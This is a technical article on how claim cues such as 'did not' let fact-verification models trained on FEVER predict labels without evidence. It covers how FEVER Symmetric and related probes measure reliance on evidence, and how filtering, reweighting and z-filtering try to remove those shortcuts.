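# Filtering shortcut examples from the training data of fact-verification models

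## Fact verification and the claim-only shortcut

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Automated systems usually do this in the two stages described in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026). A retriever picks the most relevant documents from a large collection. A verifier then takes the claim and those documents as input and outputs one of three labels: Supported, Refuted or "not enough information" (NEI). The verifier learns from a training set of claims with their evidence and labels, but some training sets let it get the label right without using the evidence.

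Much of what researchers know about this problem comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators checked against the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. In one example from the annotators' guidelines, the claim "Schindler's List received no awards" is labelled Refuted because Wikipedia describes the film as "the recipient of seven Academy Awards". The dataset avoids the words "true" and "false" because its labels describe how a claim relates to the source. "Shakira is Canadian" is labelled Not Enough Info (NEI) when the evidence only calls her a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships and the guidelines told annotators not to use their own knowledge.

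A fact-verification model that relies on evidence should change its verdict when the evidence changes. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to ever win Wimbledon, which was correct until she won in July 2019. A model that uses her Wikipedia page as evidence should label the claim Supported before the page is updated with her win and Refuted afterward. A model that uses only the claim must give it the same label both times because its wording has not changed.

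### How FEVER's claims acquired their cues

FEVER's annotators worked in two rounds. In the first, an annotator received a random sentence from one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote short, single-fact claims from it. The annotator then altered those claims in up to six ways: paraphrasing, negating, substituting something similar or dissimilar, and making the claim more specific or more general. In an example from the guidelines, "Barack Obama toured the UK" becomes "Barack Obama visited France" and a claim that Obama had never been to the UK. In the second round, annotators labelled the claims, knowing which page a claim came from but not which sentence.

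Negation was the easy way to turn a true sentence into a false one. During trials, Thorne and colleagues noticed that most annotators had trouble negating a claim without adding "not". They supplied more examples and redesigned the interface to highlight any alteration containing the word, but the problem persisted. Schuster and colleagues found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the finished training set are in refuted claims, which make up only about 20% of the set. "Failed to" and "yet to" show the same pattern. Encyclopedia sentences mostly state what happened, so claims that stay close to them rarely contain such phrases.

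A phrase such as "did not" is a claim cue, a feature of the claim's wording that predicts the label without the evidence. "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", which FEVER marks as Refuted, is a shortcut example because a model can predict its label correctly from the claim alone. A supported claim containing "did not" is a conflicting example because its label differs from the one the cue predicts. A model that relies on the cue gets it wrong.

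### What a model can score without evidence

To measure how well labels can be predicted from claims alone, researchers train a claim-only model, a classifier that uses the claims without the evidence. FEVER's development set has 3,333 claims under each of its three labels, so guessing gives an accuracy of 33.3%. Schuster and colleagues' claim-only model, built on the pretrained language model BERT, reached 61.7%, about eight points below NSMN, then a leading system that used the evidence.

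Besides wording, stored facts could explain BERT's accuracy on claims alone. Its pretraining text includes Wikipedia, so it might reject "Telemundo is an English-language television network" because it has learned that Telemundo broadcasts in Spanish. Deleting training examples with tell-tale phrases would not remove such facts from the model's weights (its parametric knowledge). To separate the two explanations, Schuster and colleagues trained an older sentence classifier, InferSent, twice on the claims alone. It reached 57.3% with GloVe word vectors, which carry some world knowledge from their own pretraining, and still reached 54.1% with random vectors, which carry none.

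Without any pretrained knowledge, the network scored about 21 points above guessing, and GloVe added three. The network could not have gained much by memorising what the training claims said about particular people, because Thorne and colleagues had kept all claims written from any one page in the same split. BERT beat the better InferSent model by 4.4 points, but the experiment cannot show whether that gain came from stored facts or from greater sensitivity to phrasing.

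Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, repeated the measurement with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and trained the same model with evidence for comparison. The claim-only model scored 61.5% on three labels, against 88.9% with evidence. After they dropped the NEI claims, the scores were 79.1% and 92.2%. The claim-only model thus achieved about half of the evidence-trained model's gain over guessing on three labels, and more than two thirds of it on two. The cues are strongest for telling supported claims from refuted ones, the distinction a fact-checker cares about most.

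Later dataset builders took precautions. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) built *HoVer*, whose claims draw on up to four Wikipedia articles. They kept only some of the negated claims and made sure that 60% of those had no explicit negation word. *Fact or Fiction* (2020) introduced SciFact, a set of scientific claims. An expert wrote its negations and avoided obvious words such as "not". *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER that adds tables to the evidence, tracked the association between words and verdicts during annotation.

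| Dataset | Constant guess (%) | Claim only (%) | Claim and evidence (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, three labels | 33.3 | 61.5 | 88.9 | Thorne and Vlachos |
| FEVER, two labels | 50 | 79.1 | 92.2 | Thorne and Vlachos |
| HoVer, two labels | 50 | 63.7 | 81.2 | Jiang and colleagues |
| SciFact, three labels | about 41 | 44.5 | 75.7 | *Fact or Fiction* |
| FEVEROUS, three labels | 56 | 58 | – | *FEVEROUS* |
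| MultiFC | – | 46.0 | 44.8 | Thorne and Vlachos |
| Liar-Plus | – | 28.7 | 20.5 | Thorne and Vlachos |
| Liar-Plus, true or false | – | 72.6 | 70.5 | Thorne and Vlachos |

The score from a constant guess matters a great deal when interpreting claim-only results. Answering Supported every time would score 56% on FEVEROUS, so the claim-only score of 58% is only two points higher, even though it is close to FEVER's 61.5%. Constant guesses can also score well in current evaluations. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tests a system on FEVER claims and on 100 claims from the newer AVeriTeC dataset, and answering Refuted every time would score 66% on the AVeriTeC sample.

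The precautions helped, though perhaps less than intended. Jiang and colleagues interpret HoVer's claim-only score of 63.7% as a sign that the claims contain few clues, but its gain over guessing is still more than two fifths of the gain with full evidence. SciFact's creators were reassured by their poor claim-only result. In a later thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), claim-only models trained on SciFact scored well above both random and majority guessing, so some cues probably survived.

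On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, whose claims come from public life, RoBERTa does slightly worse when it also receives the accompanying text. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the cues in these claims to political viewpoints, whereas FEVER's come from annotators' habits. They also point out that the accompanying text is not really evidence. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, likewise found little benefit from adding search-engine snippets as evidence on two parts of MultiFC. The snippets raised BERT's macro F1 (an accuracy-like score averaged over the labels) from 0.312 to 0.313 on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, and from 0.282 to 0.292 on those from PolitiFact. A small gap between claim-only and full scores can therefore result from weak evidence as easily as from strong cues, and removing shortcut examples will not improve the evidence.

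### Why training finds the cue first

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For a classifier, the loss on one example is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and the gradient with respect to that label's score has size $1-p$. An untrained model with three labels starts near $p = 1/3$, with a loss of 1.10 and a gradient of 0.67. Suppose it learns only that claims containing "did not" are Refuted 83% of the time. On the refuted claims containing the phrase, $p$ rises to 0.83, the loss drops to 0.19 and the gradient shrinks to 0.17. The model has then achieved most of the possible reduction in loss on these claims without comparing any claim with its evidence.

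*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses this effect. Once a network classifies an example correctly using a feature it learned quickly, that example contributes little gradient for learning other features. The paper proves that, in a simplified network with two coupled features, strengthening the dominant feature weakens the network's response to the other.

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, studied the order in which BERT learns from MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the related task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They scored every training example for its reliance on shortcut words, split the set into halves by that score and trained BERT on one half and then the other. When the shortcut half came first, validation loss fell quickly,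 then rose when training moved to the harder half.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a two-layer network can learn a shortcut before the real rule. The correct label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input alone predicts it. Fact verification is similar, since a negated claim can be supported or refuted depending on the evidence. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label most of the time. The network learned this input first and exponentially fast, and its accuracy on examples where the third input conflicts with the label went to zero, even with enough data to learn the real rule had the shortcut been absent.

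The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to approach zero as the problem grows. FEVER does not meet this condition, at least for "did not", where roughly one occurrence in six has another label. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of conflicting examples stays constant, the network eventually learns the real rule while retaining the shortcut.

There is reason to expect some such recovery. In the worked example above, the model gives the correct label of a conflicting claim a probability of at most 0.17, so the claim's push is at least 0.83, about five times that of a shortcut example. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this imbalance can be enough to move a capable model off the shortcut once it has little left to learn from the shortcut examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026)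 uses a different argument to reach a compatible prediction, that as training data grows, a learner moves from a simple feature to a complex one when the better fit outweighs the added complexity. The gradient argument explains why a model picks up the cue early, but not how much the model still relies on it when training ends.

### An available shortcut may go unused

A claim-only score cannot settle that question either, because it comes from a different model than the main model, the verifier that someone intends to use, which sees both claim and evidence. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that a baseline that sees only part of the input measures correlations in the dataset, not the behavior of the full model. Across ten datasets, they found that whether full models ignore part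 of their input depends mainly on the data.

The best-known counterexample comes from NLI. On SNLI, a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70%, against 91% with the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a hypothesis-only or simple word-counting model had classified correctly and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. A model that used only the hypothesis would have given the same answer as before. The full model got at least 76% of the rewritten examples right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for neutral to entailment, so the title's claim is slightly too strong.

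The evidence for FEVER is less reassuring. Du and colleagues used an attribution method to find the word that most influenced BERT's prediction on each training example. That word was in the claim for 99.4% of supported examples, 99.9% of refuted examples and 83.8% of NEI examples. This at most suggests that BERT relies on the claim alone, because the evidence can still determine the prediction when the most influential word is in the claim.

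Test accuracy is a more direct measure, provided the test data does not share the training set's cues. In-distribution accuracy is measured on data collected in the same way as the training data, cues included. Out-of-distribution accuracy here means accuracy on data where those cues are absent, balanced or reversed. Du and colleagues' BERT verifier scored 85.1% on FEVER's development data and 54.0% on FEVER Symmetric, a test set in which every claim appears with both labels.

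Researchers try to close that gap with two kinds of intervention on the training data. One is filtering, which removes examples, typically shortcut examples, so that learning the cue lowers the loss less. Filtering also prevents the main model from learning anything else from those examples.

Reweighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss $L_i$ by a weight $w_i$, so training minimises $\sum_i w_i L_i$. The weights make conflicting examples count for more or shortcut examples count for less. A weight of zero has the same effect on the loss as filtering the example out.

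## Testing whether a verifier uses the evidence

Most studies of filtering or reweighting for fact verification measure out-of-distribution accuracy on FEVER Symmetric, which Schuster and colleagues wrote by hand from FEVER's evaluation pairs. A model that stopped relying on shortcuts could even score lower on FEVER's own test claims.

### How FEVER Symmetric works

The researchers started with an original pair, such as the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a Wikipedia sentence that describes him as an English actor and director. They then wrote a second pair that has the same label but states a contrary fact. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more pairs with the opposite label.

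| Claim | Evidence | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth is an English actor | Roth is an English actor and director | Supported | FEVER |
| Roth is an American actor | Roth is an American actor and director | Supported | written by hand |
| Roth is an English actor | Roth is an American actor and director | Refuted | crossed |
| Roth is an American actor | Roth is an English actor and director | Refuted | crossed |

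Each claim now appears once with each label, and so does each evidence sentence. A model that receives only the claim gives the same answer both times, so it gets two of the four pairs right whatever cues it has learned. A model that answers from parametric knowledge that Roth is English also gets only two right.

The balance does not rule out shortcuts based on the relation between claim and evidence. A model could get all four Roth pairs right by checking whether the claim's nationality word also occurs in the evidence. A high score therefore means that a model uses the evidence in some way, but not necessarily that it understands it.

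Schuster and colleagues made 239 sets of four claim-evidence pairs, 956 pairs in total, from 99 Supported and 140 Refuted originals. They picked the originals at random from those the NSMN system had classified correctly. They left out the Not Enough Info (NEI) class, which they considered easy to generate. Two annotators labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time.

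Some labels are debatable. FEVER marks "Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life" as Refuted, based on a sentence about his membership in a Los Angeles street gang. The same sentence is meant to support the handwritten claim that he moved from Cuba to California when he was 15. As printed in the paper, it mentions neither Cuba nor his age, so a strict annotator could reasonably answer NEI.

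*Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found explicit negation words, the cues FEVER is known for, in only 22 of the 316 FEVER Symmetric claims it examined. Most of the contrasting claims differed by a noun or a date. A filter that removes only negated claims could therefore work as intended and still barely change the score.

### Reading the scores

NSMN scored 81.8% on the Supported and Refuted claims in FEVER's development set and 58.7% on the newly written pairs of FEVER Symmetric. Schuster and colleagues' BERT verifier scored 86.2% and 58.3% on the same two sets. The 50% expected from guessing is the wrong baseline for the FEVER Symmetric scores, even though both look only slightly better than that.

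The reason is that Schuster and colleagues scored only the new pairs, three from each set of four, which makes 717. Without the original pair, the original claim appears only once, with the opposite of its FEVER label. Suppose that a model ignores the evidence, always answers Supported or Refuted, and gives the original claim its FEVER label in a share $a$ of the sets. It is then right on the original claim in a share $1-a$ of the sets, and always right on exactly one of the two pairs with the new claim. Its accuracy is

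$$\frac{(1-a)+1}{3}=\frac{2-a}{3}.$$

NSMN had classified every original correctly, so $a=1$, and it would have scored 33.3% if it had based those answers on the claims alone. For a model like Thorne and Vlachos's claim-only RoBERTa, which correctly classified 79.1% of FEVER's two-label claims, the formula gives about 40%. A score of 58% is poor, but it is well above what a verifier would get without using the evidence.

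The test set also comes in two versions. Schuster, Shah and colleagues describe the newer one in the notes released with the data: it has additional cases and is split into 708 pairs for tuning and 712 for testing. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, scored the same BERT models on both versions. The models averaged 57.7% on the older 717 pairs and 64.7% on the newer 712, a seven-point gap that is larger than most of the gains reported for debiasing methods.

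The scores may differ because the newer version kept the original pair in each set of four. Its size, 712, is divisible by four, while the older version's 717 is not. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' BERT scored 86.1% on FEVER. If it did equally well on the original pairs and scored 57.7% on the other three quarters, its average would be 64.8%, almost exactly the reported figure. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists a BERT baseline at 55.1% on the older version and 63.1% on the newer one, where the same calculation predicts 62.7%.

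Published scores can be compared only if they come from the same version, and papers do not always distinguish between versions. Li and colleagues give the size of both versions as 712.

### How much of a difference is noise

A test set of 717 examples is small. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $n$ independent examples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p=0.6$ and $n=717$ this is 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3.6 points.

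Comparing two models on the same examples is somewhat more precise, because only the examples that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If those make up a share $d$ of the $n$ test examples, and the accuracies differ by $\delta$, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(d-\delta^2)/n}$. On FEVER Symmetric, with $d=0.2$, a gain has to exceed about 3.3 points for its 95% interval to exclude zero. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* uses a stricter rule, calling a difference significant only when the two models' 95% intervals do not overlap, which would take a gain of about seven points on the same test.

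These formulas treat the examples as independent, but the 717 pairs come from only 239 originals. The true error could be larger or smaller, depending on whether a model tends to get pairs from the same original right together. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole sets of pairs that share an original, instead of single pairs. They can find these sets in the released data because each new pair's identifier is its original's FEVER number with a suffix.

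Training also adds noise, because runs of the same method use different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the examples. Schuster and colleagues reran their BERT baseline with five seeds and got a mean of 57.5% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Their paper had reported that reweighting lowered BERT's score on FEVER's development set by 1.6 points, but that drop disappeared over five seeds.

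The ± figures in most papers are standard deviations over seeds. They leave out the sampling error of the test set, which retraining the model with more seeds does not reduce. A verifier built on a large language model can change its verdicts even without retraining. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports that repeating the same request sometimes produced a different verdict.

### Controls for a filtering experiment

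Filtering changes both which examples a model trains on and how many. The usual way to separate these effects is to train another model on a random subset of the same size. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' results on MNLI, the NLI dataset, show why this comparison matters. They trained BERT on only 63,390 "forgettable" examples, which a simple bag-of-words model either never learned or learned and later got wrong. They then tested it on MNLI and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

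| Training data | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 392,703 examples | 84.5 | 63.1 |
| 63,390 forgettable examples | 68.2 | 55.4 |
| 63,390 random examples | 79.9 | 51.8 |

Training on these examples instead of the full training set lowers the HANS score by almost eight points. The loss comes from having less data, and the selection itself helps, because a random subset of the same size scores 3.6 points lower still. On MNLI, the selection hurts, with a score almost 12 points below that of the random subset.

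For fact verification, the random subset should also match the filtered set's label proportions. For example, deleting the FEVER claims that contain "did not" would remove mostly refuted claims. A change in label proportions alone can move scores a lot. In *ProoFVer*, Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) fine-tuned two existing verifiers on the 708 tuning pairs of FEVER Symmetric, none of which are labelled NEI. Both verifiers lost more than nine points on FEVER, and Krishna and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shift in labels.

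Choosing a filter's settings on the test set can also inflate its score. Most filters require choosing a threshold or a number of examples to keep, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues point out that finding the best value for a loss-based filter would mean using the out-of-distribution set. If a researcher tries ten equally good thresholds, whose scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and reports the best result, that score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, enough to be mistaken for a modest debiasing gain. Tuning on the 708 pairs avoids this bias, but it still uses examples of the unfamiliar data, which a fact-checker facing new claims would not have.

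### Other probes

The simplest alternative is to swap the evidence automatically. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) kept FEVER claims fixed, replaced their evidence, and measured how often the prediction moved to the label that fits the new evidence and how often it stayed at the old one. They tested small classifiers that read the internal states of a fine-tuned GPT-2. A classifier limited to the states over the evidence moved to the new label about 46% of the time and kept the old one about 23% of the time.

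Classifiers that also read the states over the claim were about 84% accurate, compared with about 44% for those that didn't, but they more often kept the old label after the evidence was swapped. Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that these classifiers rely on the claim's wording. Their second experiment, with a small transformer trained from scratch, makes this doubtful. A classifier that read only the states over the claim followed the swapped evidence 96% of the time, so those states must also have held information about the evidence. The model can carry that information into them when the evidence comes first in the input. Running the swap test on the verifier's final answer is safer.

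Deleting evidence is a related test. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* describes an experiment in which Atanasova and colleagues removed information from the evidence to see whether models would recognise that it no longer settled the claim. How well the models did depended on what was removed. A model that still answers Supported after the deciding fact is removed must be getting its answer from the claim, parametric knowledge or the remaining evidence.

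Krishna and colleagues instead added superfluous evidence. Their stability error rate is the percentage of claims for which the extra text changes a Supported or Refuted verdict. It ranged from 5.7% to 12.4% across five systems. A verifier that ignores the evidence would have a rate of zero, so a low rate is good only if the verifier also responds to swaps.

All of these tests require evidence known to be relevant, because a verifier given retrieved evidence may fail by using a bad passage. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, retrieved passages lowered the accuracy of large language models on a set of climate claims from social media. Replacing the retrieved passages with ones chosen by annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across models.

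An NEI verdict can also come from a step that runs after the model. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* traced 34 claims that a fact-checking pipeline had wrongly called NEI, and found that the model had received the complete evidence for 33. The model abstained on 15 of those and gave a definite verdict on the other 18, but an automatic validation step overturned those 18 verdicts. Anyone running a deletion test on such a system should record the model's verdict before validation.

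Researchers can also change the suspected cue without changing the correct label. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for MNLI, removing a cue from an example and measuring how far the probability of the associated label falls. The models appeared not to exploit one of the paper's ten cues, but that test had only 27 usable examples and a power of 0.34 for an effect of the size observed, so the models may well have used the cue.

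FEVER 2.0, a broader stress test, began as a shared task in which some teams wrote claims to break existing verifiers and others tried to make verifiers withstand them. *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers added altered claims of their own and that the dataset has 1,174 development and 1,180 test claims. Hidey and colleagues also wrote 1,000 adversarial claims. One states that the Indiana Territory's first governor was still alive when the territory gained statehood. To check it, a system must identify the governor and compare two dates.

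A verifier can fail on a FEVER 2.0 claim while relying entirely on the evidence, so we can infer little from a low score about whether it relies on cues in the claim. The differences between systems can also be as small as two claims. Krishna and colleagues reported 82.79% on a subset of 766 claims, and the previous best was 82.51%, from a model trained on VitaminC, a dataset of contrasting evidence.

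### Where scores on FEVER Symmetric stand

| Model | 717 pairs (%) | 712 pairs (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 57.7 | 64.7 | Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues |
| BERT-base | 55.1 | 63.1 | Li and colleagues |
| Best debiasing method listed | 63.3 | 68.4 | Li and colleagues |
| XLNet-large | 68.8 | – | Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues |
| CorefBERT | – | 68.5 | Krishna and colleagues |
| CorefBERT, after fine-tuning on the 708 tuning pairs | – | 85.5 | Krishna and colleagues |
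| ProoFVer | – | 81.7 | Krishna and colleagues |
| DeBERTa with NLI training, 32 FEVER claims | – | 83.1 | Aly and colleagues |
| QA-NatVer with Flan-T5, 32 FEVER claims | – | 85.8 | Aly and colleagues |

The highest score here is 85.8%, from *QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023), which is about eight points below the annotators' 94% agreement with the labels. In this system, a language model answers yes-or-no questions about matching phrases in the claim and the evidence, and fixed rules then derive the verdict from the answers. Li and colleagues' newer comparison reports much lower scores because it uses BERT-base trained on all of FEVER, as most debiasing research does.

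Training on only 32 claims probably helps because a model can't learn much about FEVER's cues from so few, but it also can't learn to compare a claim with its evidence. DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 52.3% after training on those 32 claims alone and 83.1% when it had first trained on SNLI and MNLI.

ProoFVer did well on FEVER Symmetric despite training on all of FEVER. It writes a proof that matches phrases in the claim to phrases in the evidence, then derives its verdict from that proof by fixed rules. But Aly and colleagues found that in about 16% of cases where the two phrases were identical, ProoFVer failed to mark them as equivalent. They suspect that it had learned shortcuts to the right verdict, which its score on FEVER Symmetric would not reveal.

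## Filtering and reweighting by give-away words

The most direct way to weaken claim cues is to find the phrases that give away the label, then remove or reweight examples until those phrases stop predicting it. Finding them takes care, because any phrase that occurs only once in a dataset predicts its label perfectly, usually by chance.

### Ranking phrases by local mutual information

Schuster and colleagues ranked the phrases in FEVER's claims by local mutual information (LMI). For a phrase $w$ and a label $l$,

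$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}.$$

$p(l\mid w)$ is the share of the phrase's occurrences that have the label, $p(l)$ is the label's overall share, and $p(w,l)$ is how often the phrase and label occur together, as a fraction of all phrase occurrences in the dataset. The logarithm measures how much the phrase raises the probability of the label. Multiplying by $p(w,l)$ lowers the rank of rare phrases.

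This score can rank a common phrase above a more reliable one. Claims containing the bigram (two-word phrase) "to be" are labeled Refuted only half the time, compared with 88% for "unable to", yet "to be" ranks higher. Judging by the scores, "to be" is more than three times as common.

| Label | Bigram | LMI (millionths) | Share with the label, training | Share with the label, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
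| Refuted | did not | 1478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Refuted | yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Refuted | to be | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Supported | united states | 271 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Supported | least one | 269 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Supported | person who | 162 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| NEI | worked with | 221 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| NEI | tim rice | 70 | 0.41 | does not occur |

The last two columns are not directly comparable, because 55% of the training claims are Supported, 20% Refuted and 25% NEI, while the development set has equal numbers of each. "Did not" is about as strong a cue in development as in training, although it looks stronger in the development column. It multiplies the odds of Refuted by about 19 in training and 18 in development. "Person who" is a weaker cue in development. Some of the NEI phrases are names that happened to come up in training, and they don't help a model with new claims.

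A list of bigrams also misses many of the cues that a claim-only model can use. About 34% of the refuted development claims contain one of the 1,000 top-ranked bigrams for their label, as do 33% of the supported claims and 16% of the NEI claims. A classifier that got all of these right and guessed at random on the rest would score about 52%, compared with 61.7% for claim-only BERT.

### Balancing by removal or by weight

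Suppose 100 training claims contain "did not", and 83 are Refuted while 17 are not. Removing 66 of the Refuted claims leaves 17 in each group, so the phrase no longer separates Refuted from the rest, but only 34 examples remain. Reweighting keeps all 100 and gives each of the 17 claims that are not Refuted a weight of $83/17\approx4.9$, which makes the two groups count equally in the loss.

Reweighting wastes less data than removal, though the saving is smaller than it looks. When a few examples carry much of the weight, the result depends heavily on which examples they happen to be. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with the same variance:

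$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(83+17\times4.88)^2}{83+17\times4.88^2}\approx56.$$

If $a$ examples follow the cue and $b$ conflict with it, removal keeps $2b$ examples, while reweighting gives an effective sample size of $4ab/(a+b)$. This is always less than $4b$, or twice what removal keeps, however many examples follow the cue.

The word "nobody" in the NLI dataset SNLI is an extreme case. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) count 2,368 training examples containing it with the label contradiction and 13 with another label. Balancing by removal would keep 26 examples. Balancing by weight would give an effective sample size of about 52, with each of the 13 counting 182 times as much as an ordinary example. Either way, the model trains on only 13 different examples that contain "nobody" and are not labeled contradiction.

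Balancing the labels loses more data in FEVER because it has a third label. In Schuster and colleagues' breakdown of the claims containing "did not", the two labels other than Refuted make up 11% and 6%. Removing claims until all three labels have equal shares would keep 18 of every 100, while reweighting the claims to equal shares would give an effective sample size of about 33 per 100.

### Reweighting FEVER

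Each claim contains many phrases, so a weight that balances one phrase can unbalance another. Schuster and colleagues therefore chose the weights for the whole training set together. Example $i$ gets an extra weight $\alpha_i\ge0$ and counts $1+\alpha_i$ times. For each n-gram $w_j$ (a run of one or more words), the bias towards label $c$ is the weighted share of the claims containing it that have that label:

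$$b_j^c=\frac{\sum_{i:\,w_j\in\text{claim }i,\;y_i=c}(1+\alpha_i)}{\sum_{i:\,w_j\in\text{claim }i}(1+\alpha_i)}.$$

With every $\alpha_i$ at zero, the bias of "did not" towards Refuted is 0.83. The method then looks for the extra weights that minimise

$$\sum_j\max_c b_j^c+\lambda\lVert\vec\alpha\rVert_2.$$

The first term adds up, over all n-grams, the share held by each n-gram's most common label. With three labels, that share is at least one third, its value when the n-gram occurs equally often with each label. The second term penalises large weights, with strength $\lambda$. Since $\alpha_i$ cannot be negative, the method never lowers a shortcut example's weight below its original value and instead increases the weight of conflicting examples.

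This calculation happens once, before training. The main model then minimises $\sum_i(1+\alpha_i)L_i$, where $L_i$ is its ordinary loss on example $i$, so the method works with any architecture.

The weights did weaken the cues. The Refuted share of claims containing "did not" fell from 0.83 to 0.35, and the shares for the other nine top Refuted bigrams ended up between 0.30 and 0.35. If the refuted claims containing "did not" kept a weight of one, the other claims containing it would need an average weight of about nine to bring the share down to 0.35.

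| Model | FEVER, before (%) | FEVER, after (%) | Generated pairs, before (%) | Generated pairs, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, as published | 86.2 | 84.6 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| BERT, mean of five seeds | 85.9 | 86.0 | 57.5 | 61.6 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 76.0 | 55.9 | 59.3 |

The generated pairs are the 717 new pairs in FEVER Symmetric. BERT's published gain of 3.3 points is about the smallest that a test of this size can distinguish from noise. Schuster and colleagues later reported a gain of 4.2 points over five seeds, with no drop on FEVER. This is better evidence because the gain is more than four times its standard error across seeds. ESIM, an older network that compares two sentences word by word, gained 3.4 points on the generated pairs but lost 4.8 on FEVER, and its scores come from single runs.

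Part of the gain may come from balancing the labels overall rather than from removing cues. Evening out the labels for every n-gram also evens them out across the whole training set, where more than half the claims are Supported. FEVER Symmetric has equal numbers of supported and refuted pairs, so this change alone could raise scores on it. The paper does not include a comparison run that only balanced the three labels, which would show whether this explains part of the gain.

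### A statistical test for cues

LMI ranks phrases but does not provide a cut-off for filtering. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a test that does. They assume that in a task requiring language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label, so with three labels each word should occur with each label a third of the time. They call such tasks competency problems and treat any statistically significant departure from these even proportions in a dataset as an artifact.

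For a word that occurs $n$ times, with a share $\hat p$ of those occurrences under a given label, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $p_0$ is the expected share, here $1/3$. The 100 claims containing "did not" give $z\approx10.5$ for Refuted. If the phrase occurred 10,000 times with the same share, $z$ would be about 105.

Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 words in SNLI at the 1% level, corrected for the number of tests, which puts the threshold at a $z$ of about 5. A word that occurs 10,000 times crosses it when only 36% of those occurrences have the same label. Ranking words by strength of association alone would miss such words.

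The test also explains why large datasets show more artifacts. Gardner and colleagues model annotator bias in a two-label task by assuming that whenever a word appears with the "wrong" label, the annotator discards the example with probability $r$ and draws another. The word then occurs with the other label in a share $1/(2-r)$ of cases, so an 83% cue corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.8. Collecting more data from the same annotators reduces the random error around that share but does not change the share.

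To test whether models pick up the weaker correlations, Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on SNLI and then gave it single words. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The high-$z$ words, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "there", raised the probability of their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect could differ in full sentences.

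On FEVER, $p_0$ would need to be chosen carefully. With $p_0=1/3$, almost every common word would count as a cue for Supported simply because 55% of training claims have that label.

### Z-filtering

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, turned the test into a filter. It builds a new training set from the old one in batches:

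1. Start with an empty set of accepted examples.
2. Compute $z$ for every feature and label in the accepted set, and list the 20 features with the highest $z$ for each label.
3. Take the next batch of examples. Reject each one that has a feature on the list for its own label, and accept the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no examples remain.

If "sleeping" is on the list for contradiction, the filter rejects contradiction examples that contain it but can still accept entailment examples that do, so the word's $z$ falls. Once the word drops off the list, the filter again accepts contradiction examples that contain it.

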